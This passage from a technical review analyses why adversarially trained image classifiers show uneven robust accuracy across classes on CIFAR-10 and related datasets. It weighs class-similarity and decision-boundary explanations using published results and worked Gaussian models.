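SVHN has almost the same average as CIFAR-10, but its worst class is 13 points higher, so it can't have a group of classes around 23%. It could still have two groups closer together. STL-10 has nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10, so even a complete list of its accuracies would mostly test whether the same classes are weak in larger pictures.

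CIFAR-100 is a better test because it has 100 classes, which lowers the dip needed for significance at the 5% level from about 0.14 to about 0.05. Each class has only 100 test images, so an accuracy near 20% has a standard error of about 4 points, but that would do little to obscure two peaks 37 points apart.

In *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, Ahn trained a small network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-100 with several methods and attacked it with PGD-20. After standard adversarial training, the average robust accuracy was 22.3%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points across classes. The worst class scored 0% and the best 65%.

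A single smooth range of margins can account for these four numbers reasonably well. Fitting the threshold model above to the average and standard deviation gives s ≈ 0.7τ. The model then predicts one peak at about 5%, a long tail towards higher accuracies, and about three classes above 65%. Nothing in the model divides the classes into two kinds, but this distribution could easily be described as many classes with very low robust accuracy and a few robust ones. The fit doesn't prove that CIFAR-100's per-class accuracies have this shape, since other distributions have the same average and standard deviation.

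Ahn reports a gap between two groups of superclasses. Averaged over all the adversarial training methods in the comparison, seven of the 20 superclasses score below 13% and the other 13 score above 19%. The seven low-scoring superclasses are people and six groups of animals, including small mammals, reptiles and large carnivores. Ahn takes the gap as confirmation that easy and hard classes exist.

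That gap of at least six points is not very surprising, because 20 averages scattered at random over 30 points, roughly the range in Ahn's chart, would leave a gap that wide about a third of the time. Averaging also hides the individual classes. Medium-sized mammals are above the break, yet fox, one of the five classes in that superclass, stays below 5% robust accuracy at every training budget Ahn tried. There can therefore be a break between superclasses without one between classes, or the reverse.

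The published class-level results for ImageNet omit most of the distribution. Tian and colleagues plotted 12 randomly chosen classes out of 1,000, and did the same for CIFAR-100. Shah and colleagues computed confidence-based class scores for five ImageNet networks but reported only the lowest and highest. In each network, the worst class scored below 0.01 and the best above 1.12, on a scale that ends at 1.25. Classes spread evenly over that range would give the same extremes as classes grouped around two peaks.

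## Explanation from similarity between classes

The most direct explanation for a class's low robust accuracy is that the class looks like other classes. To make a network mislabel a picture of a cat, an attacker only has to move it into the nearest region that the network assigns to another class. If that region belongs to dog and is close by, a change of 8/255 per colour value is often enough, but the same change would usually be too small if the nearest wrong class were truck. On this view, classes with close neighbours have lower robust accuracy than classes without them.

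Similarity between classes would produce two groups, rather than just an uneven spread of robust accuracy, only if few classes had a moderate number of neighbours or neighbours at a moderate distance.

To support their suggestion that similarity makes robustness uneven, Zhi and colleagues recorded the output of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18's last layer before the class scores for every CIFAR-10 test image. They then mapped these outputs in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar items together. On the map, cat lies near dog, bird and deer, and far from automobile and truck. Their adversarially trained network most often confuses these same four animals and frog under attack. They argue that because the attack does not target a particular wrong class, it finds whichever one is easiest to reach, and the errors show which classes are close.

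The network used to make the map had no adversarial training, so adversarial training can't have caused the closeness between classes on the map. But Zhi and colleagues note that UMAP can distort the distances between classes, so their map is better evidence of which classes are neighbours than of how far apart they are.

Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, explained why an attack with no target still heads for similar classes. The last layer of a network compares the features z of an image with one weight vector w_j per class, which works like a prototype of that class. For an image of class i, the gradient that the attack follows is

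$$\nabla_x L = \Big[\sum_{j\neq i} p_j\,(w_j - w_i)\Big]\nabla_x z$$

where p_j is the probability that the network gives to class j. (Hou and colleagues leave out w_i, which does not change the argument.) Each wrong class pulls the image towards itself roughly in proportion to its probability. If the network gives a cat picture a 15% probability of being a dog and a 1% probability of being a truck, the pull towards dog is about 15 times as strong. In a CIFAR-10 network trained without their own method, almost half of the attacked dogs came out as cats, and over 40% of the attacked cats as dogs.

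### Where attacked images go

A robust confusion matrix lists how often attacked images of each class end up in each other class. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, define it with zeros on the diagonal, so that each column contains only errors. If C_jk is the share of attacked images of class k that the network assigns to class j, the robust accuracy of class k is

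$$A_k = 1 - \sum_{j\neq k} C_{jk}$$

A class can therefore have low robust accuracy because the model misclassifies many of its images as one similar class, or a moderate number as each of several similar classes.

Tian and colleagues plotted these matrices for six datasets and found all of them roughly symmetric, meaning that if the network often mistakes class a for class b, it also tends to mistake b for a. The confused pairs usually look alike, as the digits 6 and 8 do in SVHN, or share a superclass. In CIFAR-10 and STL-10, most errors confuse one animal with another or one vehicle with another, and in STL-10 the network almost never confuses dog with truck.

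The paper also gives the full counts for cat. The table shows how its TRADES network classified the 1,000 test cats before and after a Temperature-PGD attack.

| Predicted class | Unaltered cats | Attacked cats |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| All four vehicles | 42 | 97 |

Under attack, 87% of misclassified animal images are labeled as other animals, compared with the 56% expected if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The attack makes errors about two and a half times as frequent but hardly changes this share, which is 86% without an attack. This fits the similarity explanation, in which the attack pushes images over decision boundaries they were already close to.

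A confusion matrix can't show whether a cat image misclassified as a dog under attack would have been classified correctly if there were no dog class. Tian and colleagues tested this by removing dogs from the training set and retraining the network. Of 200 test cat images that the original network had misclassified as dogs under attack, the retrained network classified 119 correctly under attack. It still misclassified the other 81, presumably because the attack could also push them into another wrong class.

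This is stronger evidence than the matrix because it comes from changing the supposed cause and measuring the effect. It also limits how much one neighbour can explain. The 119 images are about 12% of the test cats, so adding them to the standard network's 25.3% robust accuracy would bring cat to about 37%, if predictions for the remaining cats stayed the same. Cat would still be in the low group, even without the class it is most often mistaken for.

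Tian and colleagues also shifted errors between cat and dog without removing either class. In TRADES, they lowered the weight β on the robustness term from 6 to 0.5 for dog alone. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cat and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dog. Cat's improvement after a change to dog's training would be hard to explain if cat's weakness came only from the cat pictures.

In *Improving Adversarial Training from the Perspective of Class-Flipping Distribution*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted which wrong labels attacked images receive. They found that each class has one highly misleading category and that the pattern of errors differs clearly from class to class. Cat fits this only loosely, because its most common wrong label, dog, accounts for just 34% of its errors in the table, while frog, deer and bird together account for 45%.

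Other datasets can have a different pattern. *Hyperspectral* images record many narrow bands of light instead of three colours, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) reports that on two such datasets, the network mislabels examples from several classes as a single dominant class. In one of them, a large share of these errors are patches of bare soil labelled as meadow. The paper reports no such pattern on two optical satellite datasets, EuroSAT and SAT-4.

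Even on CIFAR-10, the confusion between classes is less symmetric than the plots of Tian and colleagues suggest. In *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, Medi, Grabinski and Keuper measured the share of a network's errors in which each class was the wrong label. Across six robust architectures, many images were mislabeled as cat or airplane. Few were mislabeled as bird, deer or dog, although these classes had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. Under PGD, cat was again the most common wrong label, and deer had the fewest correct classifications.

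In these networks, deer loses many more images to its neighbours than it gains from them. This is a problem for any explanation based on distance alone, because the distance from deer to cat is the same as the distance from cat to deer, so the losses and gains should be about equal.

### A model with two classes

*DAFA* contains the most developed theory of how distance affects robust fairness. Its model has two equally common classes, and each image is a list of d numbers:

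$$x \sim \mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2 I)\ \text{ if } y=+1,\qquad x\sim \mathcal N(-\alpha\mu, I)\ \text{ if } y=-1,\qquad \mu=(\eta,\dots,\eta)$$

The class y = +1 is harder because its images are more spread out (σ > 1). Raising α (α ≥ 1) moves the other class further away. The classifier is linear, and it works best when it weights all d numbers equally. An attacker shifts every number by ε towards the other class, where ε < η.

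The errors depend on distance and attack only through one quantity, half the distance between the class centres along each coordinate, less the attacker's budget:

$$g = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\eta - \epsilon$$

Without an attack, the ε drops out. With A = 2√d σ/(σ² − 1) and h = 2σ² ln σ/(σ² − 1), the error rates of the wide and the narrow class are

$$R_{+} = \Phi\Big(-Ag+\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{A^2g^2+h}\Big),\qquad R_{-} = \Phi\Big(\frac{A}{\sigma}\,g-\sqrt{A^2g^2+h}\Big)$$

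where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The first theorem states that R₊, the error of the harder class, falls as α grows, both with and without an attack. By the second theorem, the difference R₊ − R₋ falls as well. A corollary adds that an attack widens this difference more when the classes are closer together.

With σ = 2, d = 100, η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the class centres are 4, 6 and 8 units apart for α = 1, 2 and 3 respectively, where a unit is the standard deviation of the narrow class. The attack moves each class one unit towards the other.

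| Distance between centres | Error of wide class under attack (%) | Error of narrow class under attack (%) | Difference under attack (points) | Difference without attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 11 | 24 | 7 |
| 6 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 |

An attack has the same effect here as moving the centres two units closer together, so the difference under attack at distance 6 equals the difference without an attack at distance 4. The attack adds 17 points to the difference at the shortest distance and less than 2 at the longest. The proof of the corollary assumes the centres are far apart relative to σ, but the corollary holds in this example too.

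The theorems give only limited support to the similarity explanation. In them, closeness between the two classes magnifies a difference in error that comes from their unequal spread. If both classes were equally spread out (σ = 1), their errors would be equal at every distance. With only two classes, distance alone cannot make their errors differ, since each class is exactly as far from the other.

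With three classes, distance alone can make robust accuracy differ between classes. *DAFA* proposes a training method that shifts weight between similar classes, and illustrates it with three equally wide bell curves on a line. Suppose class A is centred at 0, B at 4 and C at −6, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move an image by 1. With the boundaries halfway between neighbouring centres, robust accuracy is 82% for A, 84% for B and 98% for C. A and B are weaker because they are close together, and A is slightly weaker than B because it has a neighbour on each side.

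### Changing a class's neighbours

The best evidence in *DAFA* comes from training networks on different subsets of CIFAR-10. One TRADES network was trained on cat and four other animals (bird, deer, dog and horse), and another on the same cat images and the four vehicles. Cat had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when trained with the animals and the highest when trained with the vehicles.

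This result rules out the simplest alternative, that cat pictures are hard to protect regardless of the other classes. It also shows that a class can move from the bottom of the ranking to the top when only the other classes change. Together with the experiment in which Tian and colleagues removed dog, it is strong evidence that similar classes lower the robust accuracy of cat. Neither experiment shows that similarity also explains the other weak classes or the gap in the middle of the distribution.

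A further experiment paired bird with deer, horse and truck in three two-class tasks. The experiment used these partners because they had nearly identical accuracies when paired with one another, which suggests they are about equally difficult. Measured inside a TRADES network, deer is the closest to bird and truck the furthest. Under both ordinary and adversarial training, bird's accuracy rose with distance and the difference in accuracy between the two classes shrank, as the theorems predict.

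Three pairs are a small sample, and truck differs from deer in more than its distance from bird. Distance alone also can't explain which class of a pair loses more images. In the ten-class network of Tian and colleagues, deer has a slightly lower robust accuracy than bird, but when deer is paired with bird alone, it is the easier of the two, so something other than distance must make it easier there.

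### Distances measured inside a network

To compare all ten classes, *DAFA* uses the features that a trained TRADES network produces in its penultimate layer. The centre of a class is the average of its features,

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} z(x_{i,c}),\qquad \text{distance}(a,b)=\lVert \mu_a-\mu_b\rVert_2$$

where N_c is the number of images in class c. The class distance of a class is its average distance to the other nine. Its variance is the average squared distance of its own images from their centre.

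Classes closer to the others tended to have lower robust accuracy, while variance showed no apparent correlation with it. *DAFA* concludes that distance matters more than variance in determining how difficult a class is under attack, contrary to earlier theories that start from unequal variance.

The negative result for variance is weak evidence. With ten classes, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and a true correlation of 0.5 would fall short of that about seven times in ten. The result also fits poorly with the theorems in the same paper, where unequal variance makes one class harder than the other.

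The positive result for distance has a different weakness, because the distances come from a network that has already been adversarially trained. That network computes its class scores directly from the penultimate features. If it fails to separate cats from dogs for any reason, the average features of the two classes are likely to end up close together. A short class distance may therefore be a consequence of low robust accuracy rather than its cause, and the correlation would look the same in either case.

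Distances from an ordinarily trained network would avoid part of this problem. The map by Zhi and colleagues and a similar one by Hou and colleagues come from such networks, and both place cat near dog. But neither paper uses its map to compute a distance for every class and compare it with robust accuracy. The experiments that change a class's neighbours do not depend on measured distances, so they are stronger evidence than the correlation.

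An attacker needs to reach only one wrong class, so the distance to the nearest class ought to matter most. *DAFA* instead averages the distance over the nine other classes, most of which may be far away. Automobile, for example, is close to truck, but its average distance is still long if all six animals are far away.

### When similarity gives two groups

Unequal similarity can produce either two groups or a gradual range, depending on how the distances between classes are arranged. Suppose there are six classes, and an attack moves 24/D² percent of a class's images to each class at distance D. This rule is invented, but any rule that moves many more images to close classes than to distant ones gives similar results. In the table below, classes P, Q and R are close to one another, and every other pair is far apart.

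| | P | Q | R | S | T | U | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 47.5 |
| Q | 1 | – | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 47.5 |
| R | 1 | 1 | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 47.5 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | 4 | 92.5 |
| T | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | 92.5 |
| U | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 92.5 |

The classifier mislabels 24% of class P's images as Q, 24% as R and 1.5% as each of the other three classes, for a total of 52.5%. It mislabels 1.5% of class S's images as each of the other five classes, for a total of 7.5%. The distances between classes have a block structure, which splits the classes into two groups whose robust accuracies differ by 45 points.

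Two groups appear only when some classes belong to a tight block and the others do not, or when the blocks differ enough in size or tightness. If the six classes lie on a line with distances of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 between neighbours, the same rule gives accuracies of 62%, 70%, 78%, 86%, 91% and 96%, with no wide gap anywhere. If S, T and U were also at distance 1 from one another, there would be two blocks, but all six classes would score 47.5%.

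In CIFAR-10, the weak group is bird, cat, deer and dog, while frog and horse fall in the strong group with the four vehicles. Similarity can explain this split only if the four weak animals form their own block of similar classes. If all six animals were equally close to one another, each would have five close neighbours and each vehicle at most three, so similarity would predict six weak animals and four strong vehicles.

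Vehicle classes also have close neighbours. Tian and colleagues identified automobile and truck, and airplane and ship, as obvious pairs, and found that removing one member of a pair corrects the classification of many images of the other. In the invented example, moving T and U to distance 1 from each other lowers the robust accuracy of both to 70%, halfway between the two groups. Yet automobile and truck are the two most robust classes in the standard network.

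One reply is that the number of close neighbours matters more than the distance to the nearest one. The TRADES counts for cat support this. Under Temperature-PGD, the network misclassifies 20.0% of automobiles, so it mistakes at most 20.0% for trucks. It mistakes 25.4% of cats for dogs, which is not much more, but it assigns another 48.4% of cats to the other eight classes. Even if it mistook no cats for dogs, at most about 52% of cats would be robust, compared with 80.0% of automobiles.

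Tian and colleagues also found that robust networks spread their confidence more evenly on animals than on vehicles, and most evenly on deer and cat. Several close rivals would have this effect, but so would anything else that left the network unsure about these two classes. The observation is therefore consistent with the reply but adds little support for it.

For similarity to produce two groups, the number of close neighbours must jump from one group to the other. In the invented example, classes with zero, one and two close neighbours score 92.5%, 70% and 47.5%, which are evenly spaced. A gap on CIFAR-10 would require the strong classes to have at most one close neighbour and the weak classes to have several, with hardly any class in between. Nobody has published a count of close neighbours for all ten classes that doesn't depend on their robust accuracy.

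Similarity could also come in degrees. Frog and horse may be less similar to the four weak animals than those four are to one another, but more similar to them than any vehicle is. Their robust accuracy would then fall between the two groups. In the standard network, they are the two weakest classes of the high group, but their accuracy is much closer to that of the vehicles than to that of the weak animals. Degrees of similarity therefore explain the order of the classes better than the location of the gap.

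Some evidence also suggests that the order of the classes does not depend on similarity alone. Jin and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 and attacked its training and test images with AutoAttack. The weakest class differed between the two sets, even though both contain the same ten classes and the resemblances between classes should be nearly the same in both. How well a network's robustness carries over to new images also seems to vary by class.

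Frog is the hardest case for the similarity explanation. The TRADES network misclassifies 139 of the 1,000 attacked cats as frogs, more than as deer or as birds, so frog can't be remote from cat. Yet under the same attack, the network still classifies 56.0% of frogs correctly, compared with 35.6% of deer and 36.7% of birds. Being close to cat is evidently not enough to make a class weak. Frog may have fewer other neighbours than deer and bird, or the network's boundaries may leave frog more room.

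## Where the decision boundary falls between unequal classes

Training minimises the average error, so it will shift the boundary between two similar classes slightly if the shift gains more correctly classified images of the easy class than it loses of the hard one. On this hypothesis, adversarial training places boundaries where they favour easy classes over hard ones, and a larger perturbation budget ε strengthens this effect. This could explain why many more deer images are misclassified as similar classes than images of those classes are misclassified as deer, which the distance between classes can't explain.

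### Two classes of unequal spread

Xu and colleagues worked the idea out in a two-class model much like the one in *DAFA*. The class y = +1 is centred at η in each of the d numbers and the class y = −1 at −η. Class +1 is the wider and harder one, with a standard deviation of Kσ against σ for the other (K > 1). The best linear classifier again weights all the numbers equally, which leaves only its threshold to choose. With a single number per image (d = 1), the classifier predicts the wide class for every x above a threshold t, and its average error is

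$$\tfrac12\big[\Pr(x>t \mid y=-1)+\Pr(x<t\mid y=+1)\big]$$

Moving t slightly to the right removes errors on narrow-class images in proportion to that class's density at t, and adds errors on wide-class images in proportion to the wide class's density at t. The average error is therefore lowest where the two density curves cross.

As in *DAFA*, an attack with budget ε has the same effect as moving the two class centres closer together, here from ±η to ±(η − ε). The best classifier under attack is therefore the one that would be best without an attack for these closer centres.

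When σ = 1, K = 2, η = 2 and ε = 1, the narrow class has its centre at −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wide class has its centre at 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Without an attack, the densities cross where 3t² + 20t + 12 = 8 ln 2, at t = −0.34, and both are 0.10 there. The attack raises the narrow class's density at that point to 0.32 but the wide class's only to 0.16, because the narrow curve is taller and steeper. Moving the threshold to the right therefore, at first, corrects about two narrow-class errors for each wide-class error it adds. The densities under attack cross where 3t² + 10t + 3 = 8 ln 2, at t = 0.24.

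| Classifier and images | Threshold | Error of narrow class (%) | Error of wide class (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered images | −0.34 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| Robust, unaltered images | 0.24 | 1.3 | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Ordinary, attacked images | −0.34 | 25.5 | 25.1 | 25.3 |
| Robust, attacked images | 0.24 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 23.0 |

The robust classifier lowers the average error under attack by 2.3 points. It does so by sparing the narrow class 14.7 points of error and adding 10.1 to the wide class. On unaltered images the gap between the classes grows from 7.3 to 17.6 points. Xu and colleagues proved the general version for unaltered images: compared with the ordinary classifier, the robust one always makes more errors on the wide class and fewer on the narrow class. (They also state that the threshold never crosses the midpoint between the centres. It does in this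 example, but their conclusion needs only that it moves towards the wide class.)

Two details of the theory don't match the paper's measurements on CIFAR-10. In the theory, the easy class has fewer errors on unaltered images after adversarial training, but in the network, the error on ship rose from 3.5% to 6.4%, and the error on automobile rose too. The example also leaves the wide class less robust than it was before adversarial training, but every class in the network became more robust. Adversarial training cut the share of attacked images misclassified from 100% to 66.4% for dog and to 40.8% for ship.

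Both mismatches probably arise because the linear classifier can only move its threshold, whereas adversarial training also changes which features a network uses. The theory does correctly predict which classes lose more accuracy on unaltered images. Their error rose by 16.9 points for dog but only 2.9 for ship, with a similar contrast between cat and automobile.

### How the gap grows with the training budget

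If the attack pushes the boundary towards the hard class, a stronger attack during training should push it further. Ma, Wang and Liu tested this in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, using a similar two-class model with separate training and test budgets. They prove in their main theorem that the variance of the two classes' robust accuracies increases with the training budget when the more vulnerable class is at least as spread out as the other.

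The proof shows that the easier class's error falls and the harder class's error rises as the training budget grows. This widens the gap only if the harder class already has the higher error. In the worked example, the harder class starts with an error of 25.1%, against 25.5% for the easier class, so the variance falls to zero before it rises. The theorem therefore needs the added condition that the harder class starts with the higher error, though the errors do move in the directions Ma and colleagues describe.

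The experiments used three architectures trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The networks were tested at 16/255 and 20/255, at least twice the usual budget. The table gives robust accuracies in percent for a ResNet-50 under a one-step attack of 16/255.

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of ten classes | Standard deviation across classes |
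|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 28.9 | 11.1 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 37.7 | 15.4 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 39.4 | 17.7 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 41.3 | 19.7 |

Average accuracy rises by 12.4 points from the smallest budget to the largest, while the two weak classes, cat and deer, lose 4.2 and 3.8 points. These absolute losses are good evidence of a sacrifice. But the results come from a weak attack and only four classes, two in each group, so they can't show whether classes leave the middle of the distribution as the budget grows.

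The variance figures on their own are less convincing. Ma and colleagues found that the variance across classes rose with the training budget under every attack they tried. For a ResNet-18 under PGD-20 at 16/255, the standard deviation rose from 3.2 to 11.3 points. But average accuracy also rose, from 3.5% to 22.5%, and ten classes that average 3.5% have almost no room to differ. Relative to the average, the standard deviation fell from 0.89 to 0.50. Much of the growth in variance under this attack could come from accuracies moving away from zero.

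Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, ran a similar experiment at the usual test budget of 8/255. They trained eight networks with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, attacked each with ten steps of PGD, and averaged each class's robust accuracy over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Around the epochs where the networks were most robust overall, robust accuracy on the easy classes rose with every increase in the training budget. On the hard classes, especially bird, cat and deer, it rose up to a training budget of 8/255 and then fell.

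Over the last 20 epochs of training, though, every class gained from a larger budget, including the hard ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since networks lose robustness on new images late in training and a larger budget reduces that decline. Whether a large budget harms the hard classes therefore depends on when training stops.

Their result also limits what the hypothesis can explain at the usual budget. If the hard classes reach their highest robust accuracy at a training budget of around 8/255, then training at 8/255 has not yet lowered it. These classes are in the low group because raising the budget to that level helped the easy classes more.

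TRADES shows the same difference between classes when its weight β increases. Wei and colleagues raised β from 1 to 8 and found that easy classes became more robust while losing little clean accuracy. Bird, cat and deer gained little robustness and lost much more clean accuracy.

### Unequal reliability instead of unequal spread

Wei and colleagues explained their results with a model in which the classes do not differ in spread. Each image has one robust feature x₁, equal to +1 or −1, which the attacker can't reverse. It agrees with the correct label y with probability p₊ for the easy class and a lower probability p₋ for the hard class. The image also has d faint features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. They are informative together, but the attacker can shift them all. The classifier predicts the sign of

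$$x_1+\frac{x_2+\dots+x_{d+1}}{w}$$

so a larger w means more reliance on the robust feature. Wei and colleagues proved that the best w increases with the training budget, up to ε = η. The difference between the two clean accuracies follows directly from the model:

$$A_+-A_-=(p_+-p_-)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\eta+w}{\sqrt d}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\eta-w}{\sqrt d}\right)\right]$$

With Φ as before, the bracket grows from 0 to 1 as w grows. Suppose there are 100 faint features with η = 0.2, and the robust feature is right 95% of the time for the easy class and 75% for the hard one. With w near zero, both classes have an accuracy of 97.7%. At w = 20, accuracy is 97.5% for the easy class and 87.5% for the hard one. At very large w, the faint features have almost no effect on the prediction, so each class's accuracy falls to the reliability of its robust feature, 95% and 75%.

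This model does not rely on a boundary that favours one class, since its classifier has no adjustable threshold. It also predicts a milder outcome than Wei and colleagues observed. In their last theorem, both classes gain robust accuracy as w grows, but the hard class gains less. The model therefore accounts for the slower progress of bird, cat and deer, but not for their losses beyond 8/255.

### What happens when the classes are equal

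In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied adversarial training when neither class is intrinsically harder. They gave both classes the same spread and varied only how common each was. Their results concern accuracy on unaltered images.

One of the paper's examples has four strong features with means of ±1 and 48 faint ones with means of ±0.5, all with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary classifier uses all 52. The attack budget is 0.75, which is enough to reverse the faint features, so the robust classifier ignores them. When the classes are equally common, the error on each class is 0.003% for the ordinary classifier and 2.3% for the robust one. When one class is about seven times as common as the other, the robust classifier misclassifies half of the rarer class but less than 0.1% of the common one. The ordinary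 classifier still misclassifies less than 0.1% of each.

In this model, adversarial training lowers accuracy on every class by removing features, which fits the higher errors on ship and automobile better than a shifting threshold does. Removing features opens a gap between classes only if they were already unequal. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so the inequality there must come from the classes themselves.

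The same point weakens part of Ma and colleagues' argument. To explain why adversarial training sacrifices the weaker class, they consider two classes with equal spreads. The gap between the classes in their formulas then depends on a constant proportional to ln(α/(1 − α)), where α is the share of images in the stronger class. This constant is zero when the classes are equally common, as they are in CIFAR-10. Their explanation of the sacrifice on that dataset therefore has to rest on unequal spreads, as in Xu and colleagues' model.

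Hu and colleagues also replaced the normal distributions with Cauchy distributions, which produce extreme values far more often. Under some conditions, robust training then raised accuracy on the rarer class and lowered it on the common class, narrowing the gap. Since the shape of the tails can change even the direction of the effect, results for normal distributions may not carry over to images.

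In Hu and colleagues' experiments with equal numbers of images in two classes, adversarial training barely changed the gap between the classes for synthetic data and handwritten digits. The exception was a CIFAR-10 task with cat and dog, which they attribute to cat being much harder to learn. That agrees with the theory but doesn't explain why cat is harder to learn.

### Moving the boundary between cat and dog

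The closest experiment to a direct test of the theory in a trained network is by Tian and colleagues, who lowered the TRADES weight for dog alone. Cat gained 7.4 points and dog lost 8.9, which left the two classes almost level and lowered their joint average by less than a point. The theory predicts this nearly even exchange near the minimum of the average error, where a small shift of the boundary changes which class loses images but hardly changes the total.

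Some of cat's gain could be due to chance. Wei and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy often differs by nearly 10 points between neighbouring epochs, while overall accuracy changes by less than one point. But Tian and colleagues could both raise and lower cat's accuracy by changing dog's weight, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The exchange did not bring cat or dog closer to the strong classes. In the unmodified TRADES network, deer and bird score about 36% under the same attack, and frog scores 56%. If those three scores stayed the same, the worst class would improve, but the split into two groups would become clearer. The four weak classes would be within about three points of one another, and the gap between frog and the best weak class would grow from 13 to 19 points.

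The direction of the errors is another check. If boundaries sit too close to the hard classes, those classes should lose more images across each boundary than they gain. In the worked example, 35% of the wide class crosses the threshold under attack, compared with 11% of the narrow class. Deer fits this pattern, but cat does not. Cat was the most common wrong label in the networks of Medi, Grabinski and Keuper, and at its most important boundary, the one with dog, attacked dogs are classified as cats about as often as the reverse. A badly placed boundary with dog is therefore unlikely to be the main reason cat is the weakest class.

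### Margins and neighbouring labels

The theories are about how far images lie from the boundary, but the available measurements reflect this distance only indirectly. Tian and colleagues took the flatter confidences on animals, especially deer and cat, as a sign that these images lie near a boundary. They measured flatness by the variance of the ten class probabilities, which is 0.09 when the network assigns all the probability to one class and zero when it assigns the same probability to all ten.

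However, confidence is a poor measure of an image's distance from the decision boundary. HE produced much flatter confidences than the other methods, yet its average robust accuracy under Temperature-PGD was close to that of the standard network (50.4% against 51.8%). A network can have low confidence in a prediction that an attacker can't easily change, so the flatter confidences on animals show only that these classes are more ambiguous to the network.

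Attacks on many networks give a cruder but more direct indication of how individual images divide. Under attack, the 17 networks in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* were all right or all wrong on 58% of the test images. The other 4,210 images were misclassified by some networks but not others, with an average of only 263 images for each possible number of networks from one to 16. The individual images therefore divide sharply into two kinds.

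This division among images doesn't imply a division among classes. Any wide range of margins would divide the images this way, as long as the networks mostly agree on which images are far from a boundary. A class's robust accuracy depends on the share of its images in each group, and that share could take any value. The paper names four weak classes, which the networks mostly get wrong, and five that they often classify correctly under attack (airplane, automobile, horse, ship and truck), but it doesn't include frog in either list.

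Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured distances to the boundary directly. They took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and searched for the smallest change to each that alters the prediction, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on through many directions. They measured each change by its overall length, not by the largest change to one colour value.

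Adversarial training moved the boundaries further from the images and made them flatter. The flatness gives some support to the theories' use of linear classifiers, at least close to an image. But the distances are averages over all classes, so they don't show whether the weak classes have smaller margins. The sample also includes only images that the network classified correctly, so it leaves out the cats and deer that the network gets wrong even without an attack.

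Paiton and colleagues break down by class the wrong labels they found in the 50 nearest directions. They summarise the mix as an entropy, which is higher when the labels are more varied.

| Class | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 |
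| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 |
| Automobile | 1.01 | 1.26 |

After ordinary training, the four weak classes average 1.55, almost the same as the other six at 1.50. After adversarial training, the averages are 1.84 and 1.61. Cat and deer, the standard network's two weakest classes in Tian and colleagues' PGD results, also have the most varied neighbours. This fits the idea that weak classes have several competing classes.

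The fit is loose, though, since truck has more varied neighbours than dog, and bird has less varied ones than airplane, horse or truck. With only ten images per class, differences of about 0.1 may mean little. The entropy also ignores how far away each label is, so a class with many distant neighbours scores as high as one with many close ones. The difference between the groups appears only after adversarial training, so it may result from the weak classes' low robustness, like the class distances in *DAFA*.

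### From two classes to ten

A two-class theory can explain why a gap between two classes grows, but explaining why ten classes split into two groups also requires a reason that so few fall in between. Nothing in the unequal-spread model prevents classes from falling there. The table repeats the worked example under attack for a range of spreads.

| Spread of wide class relative to narrow class (K) | Robust accuracy of narrow class (%) | Robust accuracy of wide class (%) |
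|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 1.5 | 86.1 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 64.8 |
| 2.5 | 91.6 | 59.8 |
| 3 | 93.2 | 56.7 |

The accuracy of the wide class falls smoothly as its spread grows, with no sudden drop at any value of K. If ten classes had a continuous range of spreads, their accuracies would also cover a continuous range. In Wei and colleagues' model, a class's accuracy likewise changes in proportion to the reliability of its robust feature. Both models therefore produce two groups of accuracies only if the classes themselves are of two kinds.

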